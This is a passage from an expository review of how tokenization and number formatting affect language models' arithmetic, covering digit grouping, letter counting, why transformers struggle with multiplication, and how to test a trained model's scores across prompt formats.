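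Models still split numbers in different ways. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 split 922,436.38 into 922, 436 and 38, with the punctuation as separate tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro splits it into single digits. Commas therefore still change how some models group digits, but not Gemini, which doesn't group them.

Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models of 2025 on addition and subtraction, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for some of them. (GPT-5 can't switch its reasoning off completely, so its first figure is for the minimal setting.)

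| Model | Digits per token | Little or no reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | several | 76.6 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | several | 74.6 | 92.4 |
| Kimi K2 | several | 70.2 | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | several | 50.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | one | 72.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | probably one | 64.4 | 92.0 |

Kreitner and colleagues list Qwen3 as using several digits per token, but *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists the Qwen family as using one digit per token. Qwen3's direct answers to these sums also averaged 22 tokens, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's, while DeepSeek's averaged 13.

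One digit per token gives no visible advantage here. The models differ in so much else, however, that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the groups, and it leaves open how much of the 2023 comma effect survives in models that still cut from the left. What it does show is that good direct answers to long sums were still far from certain in 2025, and that written reasoning made up most of the difference. Reasoning gives a model room to rewrite a number in a better format, which is what rescued GPT-3.5. It is an expensive remedy: GPT-5 used 3,779 tokens per problem on average with long reasoning, and 21 without. (Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use a calculator but couldn't rule out that the commercial ones did.)

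A tokenizer can also split numbers too finely. Digits in less common scripts may take several tokens each. Reddy and colleagues gave arithmetic problems in 20 such scripts to four large models and analyzed the results for three of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. After controlling for script, operation and number length, they found that each additional token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. The script itself had a much larger effect, with Devanagari, the script of Hindi, lowering the odds by about 86%. Yet the models could nearly always convert Devanagari numbers into ordinary ones when asked.

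### Whether the question or the answer matters more

Baeumel and colleagues argue that tokenization matters mainly in the answer. A model that writes 578 as one token has to work out all three digits in a single forward pass, while a model that writes it as three tokens can work them out one at a time. On this view, two models with different tokenizers learn different tasks, even from the same text.

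They also argue that a whole-number token earns no partial credit for correct digits, which is true of exact match but not of the training penalty. Suppose a whole-number model spreads its probability evenly over the hundred numbers from 500 to 599, so that only the first digit is certain. Its penalty on 578 is log 100, or 4.6. A digit-by-digit model with the same information gets a penalty of 0 on the first digit and log 10, or 2.3, on each of the other two, for the same total. The real disadvantage of the whole-number model is that nothing links those hundred tokens at the start of training, so it has to learn that they belong together.

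Commercial models use the same tokenizer for the question and the answer. Baeumel and colleagues chose the tokens for each separately, training small models with 3.4 million weights to add three-digit numbers using every combination of digit tokens and whole-number tokens. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the best models of each kind, with five models per row when the digits of all numbers are reversed and four per row when they are in the usual order.

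| Question | Answer | Reversed order | Usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 100 | 100 |
| whole numbers | digits | 98.6 | 100 |
| digits | whole numbers | 98.9 | 95.7 |
| whole numbers | whole numbers | 85.3 | 89.9 |

The results in reversed order don't support the claim that how the answer is split determines accuracy. Starting from whole numbers on both sides, splitting only the answer into digits raised accuracy from 85.3 to 98.6 percent, and splitting only the question raised it to 98.9 percent. The results in the usual order fit the claim better, since models with digit answers were perfect with either kind of question, and those with whole-number answers were not.

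Baeumel and colleagues rely more on how training progressed than on these final scores. Models with digit answers learned quickly and reliably, while those with whole-number answers learned slowly and unreliably, regardless of the question's format. But those training curves come from runs with a learning rate (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights) of 0.0001. The five best models with digit questions and whole-number answers in reversed order all used a rate ten times as high. An unsuitable learning rate may therefore explain part of the apparent difficulty with whole-number answers.

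Probes of the models' internals gave more favorable evidence. In models with reversed numbers, the probes found all three digits when the answer was a whole number, but little beyond the first digit when the answer used digits. This held whether the question used digits or whole numbers. In models with the usual order, the question's format also mattered. When the answer used digits, probes found the third digit 56 percent of the time if the question used whole numbers and 13 percent if it used digits.

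GPT-3.5's errors are also hard to explain by the answer's tokens alone. It wrote answers in three-digit tokens whether or not they were longer than the numbers in the question, yet its accuracy fell from 94 to 8 percent when they were longer. If the answer's tokens were the whole problem, regrouping only the answer should also have helped more than it did. This evidence isn't decisive, because Baeumel and colleagues' claim is about training, and Singh and Strouse changed only the prompt of a trained model. But it suggests that the size of the answer's tokens matters less than whether each one can be computed from a few tokens in the question.

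Researchers rarely report how their models split numbers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from the main language-processing conferences of 2024 and 2025. Only 11 stated the number tokenization of the models they tested. Another 83 compared models that split numbers into single digits with models that group several digits into one token, without mentioning the difference. Of the rest, 20 used models with only one of these tokenizations, and 6 included a model whose tokenizer is not public. The survey doesn't show that any particular comparison is wrong, but a reader of those 83 papers can't tell how much of a score gap comes from tokenization.

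### What a model learns about a number token

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied what models learn about the thousand tokens from 0 to 999. In every language model they examined, the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network) contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. To measure such a pattern, they add up the embeddings e(n) with weights that go around a circle once every T numbers:

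F = (1/√N) Σ e(n) e^(−2πin/T)

Here N is 1,000, and a large F means a strong pattern of period T. Fu and colleagues prove that a pattern of period 10 is necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear probe to predict a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained several networks with about 300 million weights on web text. The probe was right about 87 percent of the time for a transformer but no better than guessing for an LSTM, an older kind of network, even though the LSTM's pattern was stronger. The frequencies of numbers in the text themselves have the same pattern, presumably because people favor round numbers.

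They also trained transformers from scratch on addition, using tokens of up to three digits. On sums of up to nine digits, the last digit became almost perfectly readable with both of the training algorithms they tried. When the groups line up, each answer token has to satisfy

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000

so the model constantly has to find remainders. To add 208 and 945, for example, it must write 153 and carry 1. A remainder after division by 1,000 also fixes the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

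On sums small enough for every number to be a single token, what the models learned varied with the training algorithm and the random starting weights, and the last digit stayed unreadable. With one of the two algorithms, a model starting from one set of random weights learned to solve new sums, but a model starting from another set never did. No sum went above 999, so the model never had to find a remainder, which made it less necessary to learn how numbers are built from digits. This may help explain why Baeumel and colleagues got their worst results with whole numbers on both sides.

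### Fewer tokens or better arithmetic

Smaller tokens make a text longer. Counting each plus sign, equals sign and comma as one token, the sum 8302080+3529456=11831536 takes:

| Format | Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 16 | 8 |
| Up to three digits per token | 8 | 3 |
| Up to three digits, with commas | 12 | 5 |
| One token per number | 4 | 1 |

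Generating each answer token requires a forward pass, and every token takes up part of the model's limited context window. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the 24 tokens in the first row need nearly five times as many comparisons as the 11 in the second.

Singh and Strouse wanted to see the same network trained on the same data with different ways of splitting numbers. Kreitner and colleagues did this with models of 117 million weights, trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and number problems. With one digit per token, the model scored 96.2 percent on addition and 78.4 percent on multiplication, compared with 92.6 and 29.0 percent with three digits per token. The training limit of 10 billion tokens per model didn't favor single digits, because a sum took about 49 tokens in that format but only 31 with three-digit tokens. When trained on addition alone,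 both models were almost perfect.

They also tested three ways to turn a whole number into one token. All three use a general number token and put the value into its embedding.

xVal, from 2023, multiplies a learned embedding by the number itself. That leaves very little room for precision when the numbers range from tiny fractions to trillions.

FoNE, from 2025, represents a number by its position on a series of circles. On the first circle, one full turn is 10, so 7 is at 0.7 of a turn and 8 is at 0.8. Together they make 1.5 turns, which is the same position as 0.5, and the units digit of 7+8 is indeed 5. A full turn is 100 on the next circle, 1,000 on the one after, and so on. Addition then means turning every circle separately, without any carrying:

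e^(2πi(x+y)/10ᵏ) = e^(2πix/10ᵏ) · e^(2πiy/10ᵏ)

Multiplication has no such rule. Kreitner and colleagues show that the network has to recover the digits from the circles, multiply, and then convert the result back.

The BitTokens method uses the 64 bits in which computers usually store decimal numbers: one for the sign, 11 for the size and 52 for the digits. Each bit becomes one entry of the embedding. A second set of bits stores the number's reciprocal, to help with division. To write a number, the model predicts all the bits at once.

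The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers when each model learned all the tasks together.

| Number format | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per addition problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three digits per token | 92.6 | 29.0 | 37.9 | 31 |
| One digit per token | 96.2 | 78.4 | 51.4 | 49 |
| xVal | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 8 |
| FoNE | 76.7 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 8 |
| BitTokens | 97.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 8 |

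BitTokens thus combine the best accuracy with the shortest text, but their accuracy also depended on the order of the training problems. Training began with easy multiplication and division problems and moved on to harder ones. Without this ordering, the share of a product's digits that the model got right before its first error fell from 99 to 39 percent. BitTokens also did worse than single-digit tokens at finding the average of a list, with 53 percent of the digits right before the first error, compared with 97 percent. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the number of forward passes, since a model that writes an average digit by digit gets a new pass for every digit, while a model that writes it as one token has to compute it in a single pass.

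Dutulescu and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the ordinary digits and puts one extra token before each number, with an embedding computed from the number's value. When the model writes a number, it has to produce this embedding before it writes any digits. Training it to do this takes two forward passes per example, which doubles the compute needed. They report better accuracy than a standard model on arithmetic with numbers of up to seven digits. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out that commas separate groups of digits but don't mark which group is thousands and which is millions, a gap that such methods try to fill.

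### Letters inside words

Tokenization causes the same problem when a model counts the r's in "strawberry". If the tokenizer splits the word into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two tokens instead of individual letters. To count correctly, it must have learned that the first token contains one r and the second contains two.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* with random strings made from two letters, which no model can have memorized. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to count one of the letters. Each string appeared either as ordinary text, in which the tokenizer merges neighboring letters, or in a format that gives every letter its own token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the letter a, with 1,000 strings in each test.

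| Length of string | Format | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | merged | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| 10–20 letters | separate | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| 30–40 letters | merged | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 30–40 letters | separate | 7.9 | 56.1 |

On the longer strings, neither remedy worked alone. Splitting strings into separate letters hardly helped without written steps, because the model still had to do all the counting in very few forward passes. Written steps made the results on merged letters even worse, since a model can't count letters one by one if it can't identify them. When GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly on merged strings, it always counted too few letters.

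Separating letters helped with other tasks too. For example, the model's accuracy at writing random strings of 10 to 15 letters backward rose from 8.6 to 38.1 percent. Even with separate tokens, some letters were harder to count than others. On the long strings, with written steps, the model counted b correctly 70.8 percent of the time and a only 56.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that common letters are harder to count because they have many other uses in ordinary text.

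These scores are a poor guide to current models. Even in 2024, the larger reasoning model o1 got about half of the problems with 30 to 40 characters right. But when a tokenizer merges letters, the model must still either have learned how each token is spelled or write the word out letter by letter before it counts. Writing out one word takes only a few extra tokens. Reading all text letter by letter would avoid the problem, but it would make the text several times as long, because tokenizers commonly merge runs of two to four letters.

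## Multiplication: how the diagnosis of one failure changed

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply numbers without suggesting a method. It got 98 percent of the products right for two-digit numbers, 59 percent for three-digit, 5 percent for four-digit and none for five-digit. Small transformers trained only on multiplication often failed at about the same number of digits. Children learn long multiplication at school, so the failure needed explaining. Researchers have since blamed the layout of the numbers, too few layers, the distance between the digits that matter, and writing the problem as a line of text at all.

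### What each digit depends on

Number the digits from the units up, so that 12 has a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1, and 34 has b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. The product of two single digits, aᵢbⱼ, is called a partial product and belongs in column i+j. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, describe the calculation for column k with four quantities:

```
sum of partial products   sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ  over all i + j = k
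running value             vₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁
digit of the answer       cₖ = vₖ mod 10
carry to the next column  rₖ = vₖ / 10, rounded down
```

For 12×34 this gives:

| Column | Partial products | Sum | Carry in | Running value | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2×3 and 1×4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits, from the last row up, are 408.

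Two four-digit numbers have 16 partial products. The product's digit c₃ depends on ten of them, four in its own column and six in lower columns that can affect it through carries. The carries are also larger. Adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1, but multiplying 9999 by 9999 produces carries as large as 35.

Reversing the answer therefore helps less than it does in addition, where a written digit and the two digits above it reveal the carry. In multiplication, a written digit is only the last digit of the running value, and the carry is the rest. The 0 in 408 came from a running value of 10, but 20 or 30 would have left the same 0.

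### Layout, depth and easy examples

Shen and colleagues attributed the failure to the layout of the problems. If the factors vary in length, the multiplication sign moves around, and the model has to find the sign before it can work out which digits to multiply together. They padded all numbers with zeros to a fixed length, so that short and long problems follow the same rule, and reversed the digits of the product. If the longest factor has two digits, 12×4=48 becomes 12\*04=8400.

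The model had 12 layers and 124 million weights, and was trained from scratch on 300,000 products. Each factor was equally likely to have one, two, three, four or five digits, so easy problems were common. The table gives the percentage of problems the model answered correctly without writing intermediate steps.

| Format | Four-digit factors | Five-digit factors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 1 |
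| Reversed product | 28 | 2 |
| Zero-padding | 73 | 59 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

A model trained with both changes on factors of up to 15 digits was nearly perfect up to 12 digits and got 84 percent of the 15-digit products right. When the maximum was 20 digits, the results for large numbers were poor. These tests used only number lengths covered in training, so they don't show that the method works on longer numbers.

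Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, measured accuracy on each digit of the answer. A one-layer model multiplied five-digit numbers by a single digit with 99.3 percent accuracy when the answer was written in reverse. When the second factor had two nonzero digits far apart, as in 70003, accuracy was 34 and 43 percent on the two digits where the rows of partial products overlap, and at least 96 percent on all the others. With random five-digit factors, the units digit was always right and the top digit nearly always, but the model did no better than guessing on most of the digits between them.

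Qiu and colleagues concluded that one layer can't hold several intermediate results at once, and that carries make matters worse. They tried adding layers, reversing the answer, and including more easy examples, in which the second factor has only one digit that can differ from zero. These are the results on five-digit factors:

| Changes | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Reversed answer | 0.0 |
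| More easy examples | 0.0 |
| More layers | 1.6 |
| More layers and reversed answer | 8.7 |
| More layers and more easy examples | 64.9 |
| All three | 99.9 |

Anyone who tested these changes one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. The share of easy examples also needed tuning, because too many left the model unable to do the hard problems.

### Removing the written steps gradually

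Written steps make multiplication easy to learn, but they are long. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used them only during training. Their model first learned to write out the partial results, and they then removed the steps a few tokens at a time while training continued. For 12×34, with every number reversed, some of the stages look like this:

```
Start     21*43 = 84+063 = 804
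Stage 1   21*43 = 4+063 = 804
Stage 3   21*43 = 063 = 804
Stage 5   21*43 = 3 = 804
Stage 6   21*43 = = 804
```

Here 84 is 12×4 = 48 with its digits reversed, and 063 is 12×30 = 360 with its digits reversed. At each stage, the model starts from weights that already solve the previous stage and has to do slightly more of the work internally. This is called implicit chain of thought.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer pretrained OpenAI model from 2019, using 808,000 training examples for each problem size.

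| Training | 4×4 digits | 5×5 digits | 7×7 digits | 9×9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Written steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steps gradually removed | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

For nine-digit factors, the written steps take 246 tokens, so answering directly was 11 times as fast. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used an earlier version of the idea, training a model to imitate the internal states of another model that wrote the steps. This raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit factors from 2 to 96 percent, but GPT-2 Small reached only 10 percent.

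Gradual removal is delicate. Removing 8 tokens per pass through the data worked on seven-digit factors, while removing 16 made training collapse. Removing steps from the end instead of the beginning also did much worse, perhaps because the last steps depend on all the others and leave little room to compute them before the answer. Training was more stable when Deng and colleagues occasionally removed an extra token ahead of schedule, and when they cleared the training algorithm's record of past gradients after each removal. Even so, of two runs on nine-digit factors that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed. With 11-digit factors, the model needed some of the steps, but with the rest removed it was more than 70 percent accurate at four times the speed.

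*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves its result for parity over hidden bits, the problem that Wies and colleagues studied. Training removes one level of the tree of partial results at each stage, so 32 hidden bits take five stages and five layers. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the length of the string, as it does with written steps, but the trained model answers in one forward pass. The network is simplified in much the same ways as Kim and Suzuki's.

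### Inside a network that learned to multiply

Bai and colleagues used gradual removal to find out what a successful network does that an unsuccessful one doesn't. They trained small models from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with the digits of every number written in reverse order.

| Model | Training | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | answers only | under 1 |
| 12 layers | answers only | under 1 |
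| 2 layers | steps gradually removed | 100 |
| 2 layers | answers, plus an added loss for the running value | 99 |

In the network trained with gradual removal, the first layer starts collecting pairs of digits while the model processes the question. At the position of b₂, for example, one attention head attends to a₁ and b₁, and another attends to a₀ and b₂. The results stay at that position, where the second layer can access them. To write c₂, the model needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the carry. The second layer's heads attend to the few positions that hold these pairs and the pairs from lower columns that determine the carry.

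Attention averages its inputs and can't multiply them directly. If a head gives weight α to one digit and 1−α to the other, its output is αA + (1−α)B, where A and B are the lists of numbers that represent the two digits. Different pairs of digits generally give different outputs, so later parts of the network can identify the two digits and compute their product. The network also arranges the ten digits on two parallel pentagons, with the even digits on one and the odd digits on the other.

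Two tests support this account. In the first, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit moved. The scores for the middle digits responded to all the digits they should depend on in the successful network, but to only some of them in the network trained on answers only. In the second, a linear probe estimated the running value far more accurately from the successful network's internal states than from the other network's.

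When trained on answers alone, the model learned the digits c₀, c₁ and c₇ quickly and c₂ later. It never learned c₃ to c₆, even though these were soon the only digits with errors left to learn from. It got about 81 percent of individual digits right but almost no complete products. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the penalty. They blame long-range dependency, the need to combine information from many distant positions.

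The arithmetic may explain why partial progress improves accuracy so little. Suppose a model has computed everything in a column except one partial product of two random digits. Its best guess is that the missing product ends in 0, which is true of 27 of the 100 possible pairs. So even a model that has nearly all the calculation right gets the digit right only about a quarter of the time.

The added loss gives the network a reason to compute the running value. Bai and colleagues attached a simple linear predictor to two heads in the second layer and penalized its errors:

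total loss = loss on the answer + λ · average of (predicted vₖ − vₖ)²

For 12×34, the predictor must give 8, 10 and 4. The number λ sets how much its errors count. The model never writes or reads steps, but training still supplies a correct intermediate value for every digit of the answer. The repair is therefore close to a scratchpad, except that these values are taught inside the network instead of in the text.

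### Other ways past the same obstacle

Long-range dependency can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and colleagues reached 100 percent accuracy on four-digit factors without intermediate steps or an added loss. Their model had more layers and more training data than Bai and colleagues' small model, but a more telling difference is that they mixed short numbers with long ones. Bai and colleagues followed the set-up of Deng and colleagues, in which the data set for four-digit factors contains no shorter ones.

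Zeros make most partial products vanish. In 1234×0002, each column has at most one nonzero product, so a model can learn single-digit products and carries before it has to add several products per column. This fits the results of Qiu and colleagues, whose deep model with reversed answers got 8.7 percent without extra easy examples and 99.9 percent with them. The lack of such examples may be why 12 layers didn't help Bai and colleagues. The amount of data probably matters too, since GPT-2 Small reached 29 percent on four-digit factors when it started from pretrained weights and had ten times as many examples. MathGLM, a two-billion-weight model trained on both short and long problems, got 95 percent without intermediate steps, according to figures that Deng and colleagues cite.

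A much smaller change to the format also works. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer models from scratch on a million four-digit products, padded with zeros and with the highest digit first. They chose the examples so that products with many carries were as well represented as products with few. With a separate space token between neighboring digits, the best of three models got 89 percent of products right, and the others 80 and 78 percent. Without spaces, a model got 1 percent, even after twice as many training steps. (Shen and colleagues also typed spaces, but their tokenizer made each space part of the digit's token, so the spaces added no positions.)

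The spaces contain no information about the problem and don't bring the relevant digits closer together. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that they help by reserving a position for working out each digit. Without spaces, the position that represents one digit must also predict the next. Spaces also add forward passes and might make the columns easier to line up, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the experiment included only one model trained without spaces.

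They did find the calculation at the reserved positions. They took the model's internal state at the space before the fourth digit from the right in a problem where the carry into that column was 5, and put it into a problem where the carry was 10 and the column's partial products had the same or nearly the same sum. When they replaced the state after the fifth of the six layers, the model wrote the digit that a carry of 5 would give in 84 percent of cases. The test can't distinguish between a state that holds the carry and one that holds the running value, because the sum of the partial products hardly varied. Either would mean that the model had learned, from answers alone, an intermediate quantity that Bai and colleagues had to teach, although it still learned the middle digits last.

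### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026) rejects the diagnosis in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves a few neighboring digits. Wei argues that long-range dependencies appear only when someone writes the problem as a single line and asks a transformer to answer in a few steps. If so, they are a property of the representation and the network, not of multiplication.

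Wei's alternative is a grid for binary numbers, with aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j and empty rows below for the carries. At every step, each value outside the left column moves one place down and one to the left. In the left column, an even-odd split takes place at the same time: each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes half of the rest to the cell below. Here is 3×3, or 11×11 in binary:

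```
Start    Step 1    Step 2    Step 3
1 1      1 0       1 0       1 0
1 1      2 0       0 0       0 0
0 0      1 0       2 0       0 0
0 0      0 0       0 0       1 0
```

The left column, read from the bottom, is 1001, which is 9.

The network that learns this rule is a cellular automaton with 321 weights. A cellular automaton is a program that repeatedly updates every cell of a grid from its immediate neighbors. Wei trained the network on numbers of 2 to 6 bits for 30,000 steps, though it had learned the rule after about 4,000 steps, or 15 seconds. It then correctly multiplied every tested pair of 4,096-bit numbers, which have more than 1,200 decimal digits. Each product took about 4,100 updates. The result was the same for all ten random seeds.

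Wei trained five other networks on the same grids in the same way, including three small transformers with different position encodings. According to Wei, all five predicted single steps perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to apply their learned rule repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training. Wei's explanation is that attention weights always add up to 1 across the whole grid, so a pattern learned on a small grid changes on a larger one.

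The perfect scores on single steps are weaker evidence than they seem that the networks learned the rule. Wei produced the training grids by running the correct rule for a random number of steps, up to 24 for six-bit numbers, although such problems usually finish in about six steps. Most of the training grids had therefore stopped changing, so the correct prediction was the same grid. One of the five networks included in the claim of perfect scores processes each cell in isolation. It can't have learned the rule because it receives no information about what a neighboring cell is about to pass on. Some of the transformers may also have failed because they never learned the rule, not because they couldn't repeat it. They were also tiny, with two layers and 6,625 weights, and Wei didn't try the methods that have helped transformers with longer sums.

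### How much of the algorithm the grid contains

The automaton doesn't start from two numbers. Much of long multiplication is done before it begins or by the program around it:

| Part of the method | Who or what provides it |
|---|---|
| Multiplying single digits | the program that fills in the grid |
| Lining up the columns | the layout, which sends products of equal place value to the same cell |
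| Telling odd from even | a second input for each cell, cos(πv), which is 1 for even values and −1 for odd ones |
| Moving, adding and carrying | the network, trained on correct pairs of successive grids |
| Removing small errors | rounding after every step |
| Repeating until finished | the program that runs the network |

The network has to learn a rule that fits in a few lines of code, and its training data shows that rule applied correctly at every stage, which is even more help than a detailed scratchpad gives. Comparing its 321 weights with the millions in a transformer that receives only the question is misleading, because the weight count doesn't reflect how much the grid simplifies the task.

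*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes models that learned to write out partial products but scored zero on multi-digit multiplication. For 983×43, one model correctly wrote 36000, 2700, 3200, 240, 120 and 9, then gave their sum as 43992 instead of 42269. The format required the whole sum in one step. Writing out the partial products isn't enough, then, if the model must add them all at once. Wei's format also divides the addition into small steps and trains the model on each one.

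Wei is right that the distance a single step has to bridge depends on the representation, but how much of the input the answer depends on does not. For example, 333×3 is 999 and 334×3 is 1002, so in any representation the first digit of the product can depend on the last digit of the number being multiplied. On the grid, this influence travels one cell at a time, which is why 4,096-bit numbers need thousands of updates. Wei doesn't count that as long-range dependency, but acknowledges that by this standard any computable problem can be made local. Since locality alone therefore proves little, Wei also requires the new rule to be simpler and generalize better. The automaton clearly generalizes better than the transformers, but whether its rule is simpler depends on whether the grid counts as part of the solution.

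The distances that Bai and colleagues describe are an obstacle for a language model that must give a product without written steps, because it has a fixed number of layers and can't make thousands of updates before each digit. The grid shows that this obstacle comes from the combination of problem, format and network, and that a model that fails at multiplication may still be able to learn its rules. Wei tested only binary numbers, though, and a decimal version would have to handle partial products of up to 81 and much larger carries.

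### Large models without a calculator

Even with written steps, GPT-4 got only 77 percent of four-digit multiplications and 44 percent of five-digit ones right in tests by Deng and colleagues. In a 2024 interview with the University of Waterloo, Yuntian Deng said GPT-4o struggled with four-digit factors, while the reasoning model o1 began to struggle beyond nine digits.

Newer models can multiply longer numbers. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers, which no model had solved in May 2025. The test has only seven fixed products, and their digits follow patterns, so it may overstate how well these models do on random numbers. Long products also require long additions, and *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that most of the leading models it tested,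 all from 2025 or earlier, made errors on 20-digit sums unless they could run code.

Answering without written steps is still much harder. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that most of the large models they tested got over 90 percent of three-digit products right this way. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 percent of four-digit products right, but even the leading models could not do five-digit ones. Changing how the numbers are presented doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak found that models could read numbers correctly from numerals, words, images or sound and still fail to multiply them exactly.

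Small models fail earlier, but their errors follow patterns. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) asked five small open models for direct answers to nearly 17,000 multiplication problems. On products of three-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B was right 26.5 percent of the time and Gemma-4-E2B 2.6 percent. Accuracy fell as the number of carries rose. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were only 1.1 percent off on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 93 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for random errors. In the two highest places, most wrong digits were off by exactly one, as if the model had slightly misjudged the carry. Two models from other families, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, didn't show the odd-even pattern, so models of similar size can get the same products wrong in different ways.

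## Testing a trained model in several formats

The format choices discussed so far are made before or during training, but the format of a test may also affect a finished model's score. GPT-3.5, for example, did much better on long sums when the numbers were written with commas. Testing in only one format doesn't show how much of the score is due to the model and how much to the format.

### A procedure

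Suppose the task is adding two seven-digit numbers. An evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Write down what must stay the same. Every version of a problem has to give the same information and have the same correct answer. The working conditions should also stay fixed: whether the model may write steps first, how much text it may produce, and whether it has tools. Changing these changes how much the model can compute, so they belong in a separate test.
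2. List what may vary, with values that ordinary users might choose. For sums, these could be the separator before the answer (a colon, an equals sign or a new line), the digit grouping (none, commas or spaces), the layout (on one line or in columns), and the required answer format (a bare number, a sentence or JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data). Multiple-choice questions add the order of the options and their labels.
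3. Draw about 20 formats at random from the possible combinations (54 in this example) before seeing any results, and keep all of them.
4. Give the model the same problems in every format, and run the formats side by side rather than weeks apart. Run one format several times unchanged, to see how much the answers vary by themselves.
5. Score each answer by its meaning, so that 11,831,536 and 11831536 both count as right. Count unreadable and cut-off answers separately.
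6. Report the average, the range and the worst score, along with the number of formats and problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also asks for the exact templates, the settings for generating text, the order of the items and the rule for combining scores.

Rewording can accidentally change a problem, so the reworded versions need to be checked. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had a language model check samples of their altered questions and three human experts check the riskiest kinds. In 99.8 percent of the cases, the altered question kept all the crucial information.

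### How large a range chance produces

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent in all 20 formats, so the format makes no difference. The evaluator tests each format on 200 fresh problems. The standard error of each score, which is its typical distance from the true value, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

The highest and lowest of 20 such scores differ by about 3.7 standard errors on average, so chance alone produces a gap of about 10 points, with the best format near 85 percent and the worst near 75.

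Using the same problems in every format makes the comparison more precise, because no format gets harder problems by chance. The difference between two formats' scores then depends only on the problems that the model gets right in one format and wrong in the other. If these are 10 percent of the problems, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.0 points, with different problems in each format, to √(0.1/200), or 2.2 points. The table gives the results for all 20 formats, in points.

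| Problems | Average range from chance alone | Standard error of the average over all formats |
|---|---|---|
| 200 fresh ones per format | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| The same 200 in every format | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 fresh ones per format | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| The same 1,000 in every format | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Using the same problems in every format makes the formats easier to compare, but the overall average is then based on only 200 different problems instead of 4,000, as the last column shows.

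An evaluator can test whether a measured range could be due to chance by shuffling each problem's results among the formats, recalculating the range, and repeating this a thousand times. If the measured range is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A simpler check for comparing two formats is McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where the results differ. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, 133 competition problems. The model got 96.2 percent right in free text and 91.0 percent in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, each of these 13 problems would be equally likely to be solved in either format, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would occur 9 percent of the time. So the five-point drop in JSON may be real, but this test doesn't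 establish it.

### Two colons and 78 points

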